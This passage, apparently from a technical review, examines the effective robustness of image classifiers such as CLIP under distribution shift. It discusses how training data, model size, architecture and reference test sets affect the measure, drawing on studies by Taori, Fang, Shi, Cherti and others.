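- EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), trained with the help of JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, with a $\rho$ of 1.1 points.

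These gains are small. The line predicts that a model as accurate as EfficientNet-L2 will lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, and EfficientNet-L2 lost 7.5. Standard models scatter around the line by almost as much. GoogLeNet, from the mid-2010s, has a $\rho$ of 1.01, and a wide version of ResNet-101 has a $\rho$ of −0.87. A $\rho$ of 1.1 for a single model is therefore weak evidence of effective robustness. The Instagram result is stronger because four networks of different sizes all have a $\rho$ between 1.26 and 1.59.

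More training images or categories did not always help, either. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million Google images had a $\rho$ of −0.23. Five networks trained on the full ImageNet collection, which has almost 22,000 categories, all had a negative $\rho$, from −0.31 to −1.35, even though the ResNet-152 with 11,000 categories had the highest value of the three above. Taori and colleagues suggest that the diversity or quality of the labels may matter, but their comparison can't show whether it does, because the models also differ in architecture and training method. For example, EfficientNet-L2 used self-training, in which a network learns partly from labels that another network produced, and the ResNet-101 did not.

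Taori and colleagues tested the effect of quantity more cleanly by training on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second of the images in each category. Accuracy fell, but $\rho$ on ImageNetV2 stayed the same, as it did when they cut the number of categories to 500, 250 and 125. Fang and colleagues conclude from results of this kind that the number of training examples does not cause CLIP's effective robustness. Taori and colleagues are more cautious because every dataset in their test was smaller than ImageNet. They think extra data might begin to raise $\rho$ only once accuracy on the original distribution is near its maximum.

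The numbers are much larger on ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, toys and other renditions, where models with extra training data reached a $\rho$ of up to 29.1 points. A combination of two augmentation methods reached 11.2 without extra data, and one adversarially trained network reached 22.7 with a $\tau$ of 5.7, so the finding that robustness techniques achieve little does not extend to renditions. The 29.1 is hard to interpret because Taori and colleagues did not know how many paintings and cartoons the Instagram collection contained, and a model trained on many such images faces a smaller shift than one trained only on photographs.

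### A weaker model can have a higher $\rho$

The last row of the invented example follows from simple arithmetic. If a model with $K$ categories to choose from replaces a share $q$ of its answers with random guesses, both of its accuracies change in the same way:

$$\mathrm{acc} \;\longrightarrow\; (1-q)\,\mathrm{acc} + \frac{q}{K}.$$

On a plot with ordinary percentage axes, the model moves in a straight line toward the point where both accuracies equal chance. The accuracy line is a curve on this plot, and in the example it lies below the model's path, so $\rho$ rises even though the model has not improved.

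Real training methods can have a similar effect. In Taori and colleagues' results for ImageNetV2, a ResNet-50 trained on out-of-focus images has a $\rho$ of 1.3 points, which is higher than EfficientNet-L2's, but it classifies only 32% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 88% for EfficientNet-L2. Ranking the two by $\rho$ alone would therefore favor the model that is worse for almost any purpose.

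Adversarial training shows the same problem on video. One test counts a model as correct only if it labels a frame and up to 20 similar neighboring frames correctly. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average $\rho$ of 4.3 points but an average $\tau$ of −8.5. Their accuracy fell less than the line predicts when the neighboring frames were included, but it started much lower and ended below that of the ordinary ResNet-50. On YTBB-Robust, the averages were 3.9 and −0.7. These models may well have learned something useful about small changes in an image, but the ordinary ResNet-50 was still the better choice for this video task.

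Requiring a positive $\tau$ deals with this if there is an original model to compare against. CLIP has no original model because OpenAI did not make it by adding a technique to an existing ImageNet classifier, so its $\tau$ depends on which classifier someone picks for the comparison. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) avoid this choice in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*. They call a classifier robust if it gets at least 75% on ImageNet and keeps at least 90% of that accuracy under shift. A model that guesses half the time fails the first condition, regardless of its $\rho$.

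Of more than two hundred models, only three passed on natural shifts: CLIP's ViT-L/14 version and two other image-text models, ALIGN and BASIC. They kept between 94% and 98% of their ImageNet accuracy on average, compared with 81% for EfficientNet-L2. Feuer and colleagues' rule screens out useless models, but it also brings back the effect of general accuracy, which $\rho$ was meant to remove. The model on the invented line with 99% ID and 96% OOD accuracy keeps 97% of its accuracy and would pass, while the one with 90% and 79% keeps 88% and would fail, even though both have a $\rho$ of zero.

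### ImageNet or YFCC as the reference

All of these figures use ImageNet accuracy as ID accuracy, even for models trained on other data. Miller and colleagues also used "ID" for the task's own dataset in such cases, but noted that the term's meaning had changed. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of reference test set can reverse the result.

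Shi and colleagues compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP-style models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr images. Some of the ImageNet models were also CLIP-style, trained on captions that put the category's name into "A photo of a …", so training method alone did not separate the two groups. The OOD test was ImageNetV2. With ImageNet as the reference set, the YFCC models' line lay above the ImageNet models' line almost everywhere, in agreement with Fang and colleagues. When Shi and colleagues instead used a test set made from YFCC images as the reference, the ImageNet models' line was mostly above. The models and their ImageNetV2 accuracies were the same in both plots, and only the horizontal axis changed.

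An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose model A was trained on ImageNet and gets 75% on the ImageNet test and 65% on the YFCC test, while model B was trained on YFCC and gets 65% and 75%. Both get 60% on the shifted data. If the invented line is applied to ImageNet accuracy, it predicts 60% for A and 50% for B, so A has a $\rho$ of zero and B has +10. If the same line is applied to YFCC accuracy, A has +10 and B has zero. Each model looks robust when the reference test doesn't match its training data, because it scores lower on that test and the line therefore predicts a lower shifted accuracy.

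### Two reference sets at once

Shi and colleagues' solution is to predict OOD accuracy from both reference accuracies together. With $x$ for the accuracy on a test set that matches one group's training data and $y$ for the accuracy on a test set that matches the other's, the baseline becomes

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x, y) = w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b,$$

and effective robustness is again the actual OOD accuracy minus the baseline. The formula describes a plane where the old one described a line. If the two weights are equal, models A and B get the same prediction, and neither has an advantage over the other.

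The method needs a labelled test set from each source, and web captions don't come with ImageNet labels. Shi and colleagues labelled images by searching their tags or captions for ImageNet category names, and kept an image only if exactly one category matched. They then held out 50 images from each category that had at least 100. The resulting test sets have 22,550 images in 451 categories for YFCC, and 20,400 in 408 categories for LAION, another collection of image-text pairs from the web. Nobody checked the labels by hand, so some are presumably wrong.

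To fit the plane, they needed models with many combinations of the two accuracies. They trained ResNets on ImageNet, and CLIP-style models on YFCC-15M and on 15 million pairs from LAION. They also trained on random fractions of each dataset and on mixtures of ImageNet with one of the other two. The OOD tests were ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

With LAION in the comparison, the plane fitted much better than the line, especially on the artwork datasets, where $R^2$ rose from 0.216 to 0.982 (ImageNet-R) and from 0.281 to 0.937 (ImageNet-Sketch). On ObjectNet it rose only from 0.849 to 0.906, and on ImageNetV2 the line already fitted very well. A second predictor always improves the fit a little, but with 107 models, an uninformative one would not produce gains as large as those on artwork.

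### How much of the CLIP-style advantage survives

The next table gives average $\rho$ over the four OOD tests, in percentage points. The last four rows show models that Shi and colleagues did not use to fit the plane, so they are a better test of it.

| Models | ImageNet as the only reference | Two reference sets |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet models, compared with YFCC | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| YFCC models | 2.59 | 0.77 |
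| ImageNet models, compared with LAION | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| LAION models | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on YFCC | 5.98 | 1.26 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION-400M | 22.59 | 1.30 |
| SLIP, trained on YFCC | 10.56 | 3.19 |
| WiSE-FT, pretrained on LAION | 8.29 | 4.68 |

The first four rows need careful reading because Shi and colleagues fitted their baselines to all the groups together, whereas Taori and colleagues used only standard ImageNet models. Fitting to all the groups makes the deviations average about zero across all the models, so the gap between two groups is more informative than either group's own value. The gap between YFCC and ImageNet models shrank from 4.2 points to 0.7, and the gap between LAION and ImageNet models shrank from 11 points to almost nothing.

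OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP, and its LAION version was trained on the full 400 million pairs. This version has the largest apparent advantage, and on average about 6% of that advantage remained with two reference sets. Its $\rho$ fell from 38.9 to −1.3 on ImageNet-Sketch and from 39.8 to 7.5 on ImageNet-R. The latter is still more than most techniques in Taori and colleagues' study achieved on any natural shift.

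SLIP and WiSE-FT kept more of their gains. SLIP adds a second training task to CLIP's, learning from images without captions. WiSE-FT fine-tunes a CLIP-style model on ImageNet and then averages its parameters with those from before fine-tuning. On ImageNet-Sketch, the WiSE-FT models from LAION still had a $\rho$ of 10.2. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this, because both methods may change what counts as the model's training distribution, in which case the two reference sets would no longer cover it.

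Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern on the CIFAR-10 replications, where networks trained on ImageNet lie above the line for models trained on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10.2, the ImageNet networks' average $\rho$ was 3.9 points with CIFAR-10 as the only reference, but 0.6 points when ImageNet was added as a second reference.

From these results they conclude that CLIP-style models in zero-shot use generally have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers. That is right under their definition, but at equal ImageNet accuracy, the LAION models still did about 19 points better on ImageNet-R than the ImageNet models, relative to the common line. The second reference set shows that one could have predicted this difference from the models' accuracy on LAION images, but it doesn't remove the difference. If training on LAION images helps a model recognize paintings and toys, it will probably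 also improve the model's accuracy on the LAION test, so the regression will count that benefit as ordinary accuracy on LAION.

So the disagreement with Fang and colleagues is mostly about what to call the gain, since both groups trace it to the training data. For a user who has only ImageNet scores and wants to know which model will be more accurate on drawings, the relevant measure is $\rho$ with ImageNet as the reference. Testing whether CLIP's way of training reduces the accuracy a network loses outside its own training distribution requires something like the two-set version, and by that measure it barely does.

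The two-set version also requires knowing what each model was trained on, so researchers can't apply it directly to OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training data are private. It isn't meant to replace the usual measure for models with the same training data, and the two measures can rank such models differently. Among the 14 LAION models, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.49 on ImageNetV2 and 0.65 on ImageNet-R. The two-set version also assumes that ImageNet, YFCC and LAION are closer to one another than to the OOD test sets, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for models trained on very large web collections. If LAION contains many drawings, for example, drawings are not really out of distribution for a LAION model, and neither version of $\rho$ measures how well that model handles a shift.

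## What changes when only the model gets larger

A larger model can have higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy than a smaller one without having higher effective robustness, so the claim that larger models are more robust can refer to either measure. There is plenty of evidence that larger models have higher OOD accuracy, but few researchers have compared effective robustness at different sizes. Researchers can attribute either gain to size alone only if they train all the models on the same data.

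Many of the measures in this literature improve whenever a model moves up the accuracy line. Suppose a larger network raises ID accuracy from 75% to 80%, and both networks lie on the invented line from the earlier examples:

| Measure | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 75% | 80% |
| OOD accuracy | 60% | 66% |
| Reduction in OOD error | – | 15% |
| Correct ID answers lost under the shift, net | 20% | 18% |
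| $\rho$ | 0 | 0 |

The larger network looks more robust in every row except the last. It is the better network for someone who only wants fewer mistakes on shifted data, but its accuracy on that data improves only as much as its higher ID accuracy predicts.

### CLIP models of different sizes

The usual evidence that size adds no effective robustness comes from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained five ResNets and three vision transformers on the same 400 million image-text pairs, then trained the largest transformer a little longer on higher-resolution images. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. In a name such as ViT-L/14, L is the network's size and 14 is the patch width in pixels. Across the five ResNets, average zero-shot error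 over 39 evaluations fell smoothly as computation rose by a factor of 44, so larger CLIP models were more accurate with the training data fixed.

To measure robustness, Radford's group plotted each model's ImageNet accuracy against its average accuracy on seven natural shifts. All the zero-shot CLIP models had much higher effective robustness than existing ImageNet models and reduced the gap between the two accuracies by up to 75%. Radford's group drew no conclusion about size in discussing these results, but Fang and colleagues wrote that the group had shown that architecture and size do not affect the robustness of CLIP models.

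The plot is weaker evidence than that suggests. Other settings changed along with network size. The smallest ResNet took images 224 pixels wide and the largest 448, and the text encoder grew too. A bigger problem is that each network contributes only one point. Larger CLIP models are also more accurate, so a rising line through the points could be a single line that all sizes share, or it could connect points from several parallel lines, each slightly higher than the line for the next smaller size. Telling these possibilities apart requires training each size on several amounts of data, so that a small network and a large one reach the same ImageNet accuracy.

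In *Scaling (Down) CLIP*, Li, Xie and Cubuk (2024) varied the vision encoder from ViT-Ti/16, the smallest, to ViT-L/16 and kept the text encoder the same. They drew ten subsets from WebLI, a collection of image-text pairs from the public web. The subsets had the same distribution and quality and ranged from 10 million to 3.4 billion English pairs. On most of the out-of-distribution test sets, larger vision encoders were more accurate than smaller ones with the same ImageNet accuracy.

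This finding is evidence that size itself can raise effective robustness. Shi and colleagues object that ImageNet accuracy is an unfair reference for models with different training data, but that objection applies much less here because all the models learned from one source. However, Li and colleagues report the finding in a single sentence, supported by plots, and do not estimate how large the effect is or how much it varies between training runs. The finding also differs from that of Miller and colleagues, whose small CIFAR-10 classifiers stayed on one line as the number of parameters changed. Perhaps size matters only when the training data are varied enough for a larger network to learn something extra, but neither experiment tests this.

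There is less evidence from language models. The closest counterpart to the CLIP comparison is in *LLMs on the Line*, where small models of different sizes stayed on the same loss curve. Radford and colleagues also cite Hendrycks's group, which found that pretraining improved relative robustness in sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative), and Miller's group, which found little evidence of effective robustness in question answering. As Radford and colleagues describe them, neither finding separates the effect of size from that of pretraining.

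### The same network with different data

Researchers can also hold the network fixed and see whether its robustness changes. Radford's group kept the image encoder of their best CLIP model unchanged and fitted a new final layer to the labelled ImageNet training images. ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.2% to 85.4%. Accuracy also rose on ImageNetV2, but it fell on four other shifted sets, by between 1.9 points (ImageNet-A) and 4.7 points (ImageNet-R).

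Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9 points, which would normally bring a large gain on the shifted sets as well, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Most of the effective robustness disappeared. The image encoder had as many parameters as before, so a shortage of parameters can't explain the loss. The model kept more of its effective robustness when the researchers used only a few labelled images per category, and lost more as they added images.

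*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) compares training sets within each network architecture. In each one, the most robust models were zero-shot CLIP models pretrained on broad collections such as LAION, YFCC-15M or OpenAI's own dataset. CLIP models trained on captioned ImageNet photographs were not robust, and neither were ordinary ImageNet classifiers. These comparisons show that changing the data can produce or remove effective robustness when the architecture stays the same. Size may still have an effect, but no experiment on size has found one as clear.

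### Size, data and training time varied separately

The most systematic evidence that size raises OOD accuracy comes from Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They compared ResNet-50 with ResNet-101x3, which is deeper and has layers three times as wide. They trained the networks on about 1 million to 13 million images from the full ImageNet collection, testing every combination of several dataset sizes and training lengths. They then fine-tuned the networks on standard ImageNet and tested them on shifted images. They repeated the experiment with images from Google's JFT collection.

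This design separates the effects of model size, dataset size and training time. With the dataset and training time fixed, the larger network reduced error by 5–20% in many comparisons, and the reduction was generally greater with more images and longer training. For ResNet-101x3, going from the smallest dataset and shortest training to the largest dataset and longest training reduced OOD error by 20–30%. These ranges don't show that data matter more than model size, because a 13-fold increase in images and the step from one ResNet to the other have no common unit. In some cases, the larger network did worse when it trained for a long time on only part of the ImageNet collection, probably because it overfitted.

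The experiment supports the claim about OOD accuracy but doesn't test effective robustness. The larger network in the invented example reduced OOD error by 15% while staying exactly on the line. Some accuracy lines are steep, as the one for ImageNet-A is above ResNet-50's accuracy, so a marginal gain on ImageNet can bring a large OOD gain without moving a model off the line. Djolonga and colleagues write that scale improves OOD performance "disproportionately" while ImageNet accuracy improves only marginally, but this doesn't necessarily show a gain in effective robustness. The paper's separate analysis of 39 existing models is consistent with this reading, since most of the robustness measures added little information about a model beyond its ImageNet accuracy.

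"On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks" compares ResNet-50 with a larger network on about 611,000 test images, made by pasting 614 cut-out objects onto 867 natural backgrounds and changing each object's size, position or angle. ResNet-50 did well on objects in some positions and badly on others, while the larger network's accuracy was more even. More pretraining data had a similar effect, especially for the larger network. These results make it plausible that model size helps a network learn to recognize an object, such as a teapot, when it is small or off-center. But accuracy also tends to become more even as a model approaches the ceiling on the easy cases, and the paper does not compare large and small networks with equal accuracy.

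*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) extends the comparison to transformers. With pretraining on JFT-300M held fixed, error fell steadily on both the robustness tests and the ordinary ImageNet test as the number of parameters rose by up to a factor of 100. Within each family of models, the rate was fairly similar across datasets, as one would expect if larger models mostly move along a line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under shift. Vision transformers gained more from additional parameters than ResNets did, so the benefit of adding parameters also depends on the architecture.

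Djolonga and colleagues say the new datasets in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, by Hendrycks's group, provide evidence both for and against popular explanations of robustness, including larger models.

### Scaling laws for CLIP

Larger projects usually increase size, data and training time together. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained open versions of CLIP with five sizes of vision transformer. Their datasets held 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion pairs from LAION, and the models processed 3, 13 or 34 billion examples in training, with repeats. They sorted the models by total computation $C$, took the best one in each range, and fitted the error $E$ to

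$$E = \beta C^{\alpha}.$$

A more negative $\alpha$ means that error falls faster as computation grows. The same formula was also fitted to OpenAI's models, which were trained on the private dataset WIT-400M.

| Training data | $\alpha$, ImageNet | $\alpha$, shifted sets | Error reduction with 10 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | −0.11 | −0.13 | 22% on ImageNet, 26% on shifted sets |
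| WIT-400M | −0.16 | −0.24 | 31% on ImageNet, 42% on shifted sets |

The last column follows from the formula, since ten times the computation multiplies the error by $10^{\alpha}$. In both rows, error falls faster on the shifted sets than on ImageNet. One can also remove $C$ from the two fits to see how the errors are related:

$$E_{\text{OOD}} \propto E_{\text{ID}}^{\,\alpha_{\text{OOD}}/\alpha_{\text{ID}}}.$$

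The exponent is about 1.2 for LAION and 1.5 for WIT-400M. When errors are small, it is roughly the slope of an accuracy line on the logit scale, which describes how steeply OOD accuracy rises with ImageNet accuracy for models from one source. Testing whether larger models gain effective robustness would require comparing this slope with the slope for ordinary ImageNet models on the same tests. Cherti and colleagues did not make this comparison, and they leave scaling laws that control for ImageNet accuracy to future work. An exponent above 1 is not surprising, because the average over shifted sets includes ImageNet-A, whose line is unusually steep.

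The LAION result is weak evidence about size alone because the best models with more computation could also have more data and longer training. The WIT-400M result isolates size better, since OpenAI trained all its models on the same dataset, but it covers only three models, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. The two B models have almost the same number of parameters, about 150 million each, and differ mainly in patch size, which determines how finely they divide the image. Only the step from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 adds many parameters, and it also changes the patch size.

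The OpenAI and LAION models had identical architectures and similar training procedures, but they improved with scale at different rates. OpenAI's models improved faster at classification, while the LAION models improved faster at retrieval (finding the image that matches a caption, or the reverse). The main difference in procedure was the number of examples per training step, and varying it in control experiments changed the results by only 0.2–0.5%. Cherti and colleagues suspect that the training data cause the difference, perhaps because OpenAI collected images closer to ImageNet's categories. If so, how much a model gains from scale depends on its data.

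### Parameter counts and resistance to attack

One recent result seems to strongly favor model size. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 published vision models trained on datasets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their "attacks" included random changes in color and brightness, geometric patterns laid over the image, pasted objects, simulated fog and other corruptions, and the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R. For each attack they measured the success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the change.

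They first fitted the average success rate to dataset size and to model size separately. Ten times as much data went with a success rate 3.2 points lower, and ten times as many parameters went with one 13.4 points lower. But larger models in the sample also tended to have larger datasets, with a correlation of 0.59, so a separate fit credits each factor with some of the other's effect. With both factors in one formula, the result was

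$$\mathrm{ASR} = -0.46\,\log_{10}(x_{\text{data}}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(x_{\text{model}}) + 137.67,$$

where ASR is the attack success rate in percent, $x_{\text{data}}$ is the number of training images and $x_{\text{model}}$ is the number of parameters. The effect of data nearly vanished, while the effect of size hardly changed. The fall from 3.2 to 0.46 is about what one would expect if models with ten times the data had roughly 1.6 times as many parameters.

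The joint fit accounts for the correlation between the two numbers, but not for other differences among the 36 models, which came from many organizations and differ in architecture, training method, image resolution and data source. The formula also counts images without regard to their variety or quality. DINOv2-G, a large network trained without labels or captions, had the lowest success rate, 10.3%, although it used only 142 million carefully selected images, less than a hundredth of the number used for some other models. A small but well-chosen dataset like this makes quantity look unimportant in the formula. The choice of data may still matter, and Zimmerli and colleagues emphasize data quality over raw scale.

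Some comparisons within the sample are better controlled. The four DINOv2 models used the same dataset and ranged from 23 million to 1.1 billion parameters, and their success rates fell as size increased. Among CLIP models with the same architecture, those with more data almost always did better. Increasing either model size or the amount of data therefore seems to help when the other stays fixed.

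The success rate doesn't measure effective robustness either. It excludes images that a model already got wrong, which removes only part of a more accurate model's advantage. In the invented example, the share of correct answers lost under the shift fell from 20% to 18% even though $\rho$ was zero. Zimmerli's group used this calculation as an approximation where they had no unaltered versions of the images.

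Five of the six kinds of attack also use computed changes to images, but most of the evidence on CLIP concerns natural shifts, and results for one kind of shift often don't carry over to the other. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP improves on comparable standard models under natural shifts but generally not in other conditions, including synthetic shifts.

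The apparent effect of size can also depend on the type of attack. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) tested 18 ImageNet models with adversarial attacks, which look for small changes that cause mistakes. Architecture mattered more than size. Models within one family were about equally robust despite large differences in size, and deeper versions of ResNet, DenseNet and Inception did only slightly better than shallower ones on one measure of distortion. AlexNet, with about 60 million parameters, was the most robust.

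### Can architecture outweigh data quantity?

If parameters help more in some architectures than in others, a better architecture might make up for a smaller dataset. Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) suggest in *CLIMP* that architecture can outweigh the scale of the data. They replaced both of CLIP's transformers with versions of Mamba, which carries a running summary of its input instead of comparing every part with every other part. On the ImageNet-O test set, CLIMP did better than a CLIP model trained on a dataset 167 times as large.

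The main CLIMP experiment is fairly well controlled. All the models trained on CC12M, a set of about 12 million image-text pairs, for the same number of passes, and all used vision encoders with about 86 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet. But the text encoders differed. CLIMP used Mamba language models with 1.3 or 1.4 billion parameters, while the transformer models used a Llama model with about 1 billion, so the experiment compares whole systems, not just vision encoders. Over five shifted test sets, the better version of CLIMP averaged 35.2% and the best transformer 33.2%.

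Much of the advantage comes from ImageNet-O, where CLIMP with Mamba-2 scored 49.8%, compared with 40.1% for the best transformer. On the other four sets (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch), both models averaged about 31.5%, and the transformer was slightly ahead on three. Shabtay and colleagues compare average OOD accuracy without adjusting it for ImageNet accuracy, so the result doesn't establish a gain in effective robustness.

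The comparison with the larger dataset has weaker controls, because the CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B's 2 billion pairs differed from CLIMP in its text encoder and training procedure as well as its vision encoder. The factor of 167 also leaves out the ImageNet images and the text used to pretrain CLIMP's encoders. The experiment suggests that architecture can matter on some tests when the paired data are the same, but it does not show that a better architecture can replace 2 billion image-text pairs. It also does not directly test the effect of model size, because the vision encoders in the main comparison were roughly the same size.

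### Larger models get more out of large datasets

Part of the disagreement over model size comes from assuming that it always has the same effect. In experiments by Li's group, ViT-L did worse than all the smaller ViTs when the models saw fewer than 100 million examples once each. With more examples, the larger models did better, and their lead grew with the dataset. When the group fitted a new final layer to each encoder, ViT-Ti/16 stopped improving once its pretraining set passed 25 million pairs, while ViT-L/16 kept improving up to 400 million. The group describes this as an effect of data diversity, but all the subsets had the same distribution and differed in how many distinct examples they contained.

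In Djolonga's experiments, the advantage of ResNet-101x3 also generally grew with the size of the training set. The benefit of more data depends on training time too. In experiments by Cherti's group, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 did no better, and sometimes worse, with 2 billion pairs than with 400 million when they processed 3 or 13 billion examples during training. The larger dataset clearly helped when they processed 34 billion.

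An experiment that varies size on a small dataset may underestimate what size can do, while one that scales everything together can make gains from the data look like gains from size. When size helps, it seems to help a model learn more of what its training data contain. It may not make up for kinds of data that are missing. Zero-shot CLIP, despite its 400 million training pairs, read the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard and very easy dataset, with only 88% accuracy, worse than a simple classifier that worked directly on the pixels. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training set and found almost no images that looked like MNIST digits.

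## Experiments on why CLIP is robust

CLIP loses about 6 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, where standard ImageNet models lose about 12. Fang and colleagues looked for the cause by elimination, with five candidates:

- the number of training images
- the source of those images
- the use of language during training
- the use of language at test time, in the form of prompts
- the contrastive loss

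They ran no new experiment on the number of images because they thought the random-subset results from Taori's and Miller's groups were enough to rule it out as the reason CLIP is robust.

### Captions and labels on the same images

Models trained on captions and models trained on labels usually learn from different pictures, so a difference between them could come from either the text or the pictures. Fang's group therefore built ImageNet-Captions, in which each photograph has both an ImageNet label and the text its owner wrote on Flickr. A 2011 release of ImageNet listed the web address of every image, and the group could still retrieve the title, description and tags for many of them from Flickr. They kept only photographs that were also in the standard 2012 training set and removed offensive text, which left 463,622 images. The captions are untidy, and a photograph of a payphone, for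 example, is titled "A Phone Call at Night", but for 94% of the images the text includes the name of the category.

The researchers trained a CLIP model on the images and captions, with a ResNet-50 as its image encoder. They then trained the same encoder on the same images with labels in place of captions. The label model was much more accurate on ImageNet (48.7%, compared with 31.5%), so a direct comparison of their OOD scores would say little about robustness. Label models trained on only part of the images make a better comparison:

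| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Captions, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 40% of images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Captions, with OpenAI's text encoder | 38.3 | 30.2 | 15.5 | 5.0 | 11.6 |
| Labels, 60% of images | 41.2 | 33.0 | 16.7 | 7.2 | 11.2 |

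If we interpolate between the two closest label models in the table, a label model with 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet would score about 25% on ImageNetV2, 12% on ImageNet-R, 4% on ImageNet-Sketch and 7% on ObjectNet. The caption model scored slightly lower on the first three and about 2 points higher on ObjectNet. It may have a small advantage on ObjectNet, but this is much smaller than the gap between CLIP and ordinary classifiers.

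Fewer than half a million captions may be too few to learn much about language, whereas OpenAI's text encoder had learned from 400 million. For the model in the fourth row of the table, Fang's group therefore used that encoder, froze its parameters, and trained a new image encoder against it. Accuracy rose, but the model stayed close to the same trend. If CLIP's robustness came from what its text encoder had learned, the new model should have gained some of it.

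They also replaced every caption with a sentence such as "A photo of a payphone", which contains no more information than the label. ImageNet accuracy rose to 50.5%, slightly higher than the label model's, so the photographers' extra words had lowered accuracy on balance. Robustness didn't improve.

### Robustness without a text encoder

If the images matter and the captions don't, a model trained on the right images should become robust without learning any language. Fang's group tested this on YFCC-15M, the Flickr collection on which CLIP-style training produces effective robustness. They started from a vision transformer that another group had trained with SimCLR, a method that uses no labels or captions. SimCLR trains a network to recognize that two altered copies of an image, such as two different crops, come from the same original.

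To turn this network into a classifier, the researchers searched each image's title and description for the names of ImageNet categories. They kept an image if exactly one category matched and used that category as its label. This left about 1.7 million images, 11% of the collection, and the network trained on them for one pass.

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
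| SimCLR, then matched labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Both models kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy under distribution shift. This is the best evidence in the paper that the source of the images produces the robustness, since the second model had no text encoder and used a small fraction of the text. The second model still depended on language, because its labels came from people's captions. Fang and colleagues describe the effect of language as indirect, in that captions let developers train on a wide range of images that nobody has sorted into categories.

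Captions may have another advantage, unrelated to distribution shift. The matched labels were extremely uneven, with 280,351 images in the largest category and one in the smallest. The researchers' classifier reached only 15.0% on ImageNet when they drew training images at random, and 32.1% when they drew equally from every category. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, found that CLIP's training is less affected by such imbalance than ordinary classification is. At each step, CLIP compares an image only with the texts in the current batch, so a rare category competes with only some of the common ones. An ordinary classifier became less biased toward common categories when Wen and colleagues gave it a random subset of the categories at each step. Their paper uses "robustness" to mean a weak link between how common a category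 is and how well the model recognizes it, which is different from staying accurate on sketches.

### Prompts and the contrastive loss

To test the effect of prompts, Fang and colleagues took a trained CLIP model and changed only the texts that describe the categories. They tried OpenAI's templates, bare category names, and names surrounded by random words, and they varied the number of templates and synonyms. In more than a hundred experiments, the wording often changed accuracy a lot. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate, and mixing the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect.

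To test whether the loss explains CLIP's robustness, Fang's group evaluated models trained on ImageNet photographs with SimCLRv2, SimSiam, SwAV and similar methods. These had little or no effective robustness. MAE, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of an image, did better than the others but was still far less robust than CLIP. MAE isn't a contrastive method, and Fang's group doesn't explain why it did better.

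### Gaps in the elimination

Fang's group concludes that the training distribution almost entirely determines CLIP's robustness. Their experiments support the claim that the image source has a large effect, but they don't rule out some other explanations.

The experiments do not rule out a combination of causes, in which contrastive training helps only when the images are varied. The tests of captions and of contrastive losses used ImageNet photographs, and the successful model without a text encoder began with SimCLR, which is itself a contrastive method. A classifier trained only on the matched YFCC labels would have tested this possibility, but those that Fang's group trained from scratch reached at most 5.7% on ImageNet, too low for a useful comparison.

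The paper also did not examine model size systematically, relying instead on the CLIP developers' plot. Its appendix includes a run with a smaller network, a ResNet-18 trained on all the ImageNet-Captions labels. This network scored 40.5% on ImageNet, about the same as the ResNet-50 trained on 60% of the images, but it did better on ImageNet-R (19.1% versus 16.7%), ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. The result does not support the idea that a bigger network is more robust at equal accuracy, although it is only one run.

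Most of the new models were also far less accurate than OpenAI's best, so applying the results to CLIP itself assumes that the trends continue at higher accuracy. None of the experiments measured diversity, either. Fang's group compared two sources of images, ImageNet and YFCC. The source that produced more robustness is plausibly more diverse, but the two also differ in other ways.

### Six web sources and their mixtures

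In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) studied how the source of training data affects robustness. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on six collections of image-text pairs and plotted a separate accuracy line for each collection.

| Source | Origin | Pairs | Stood out on |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 15 million | – |
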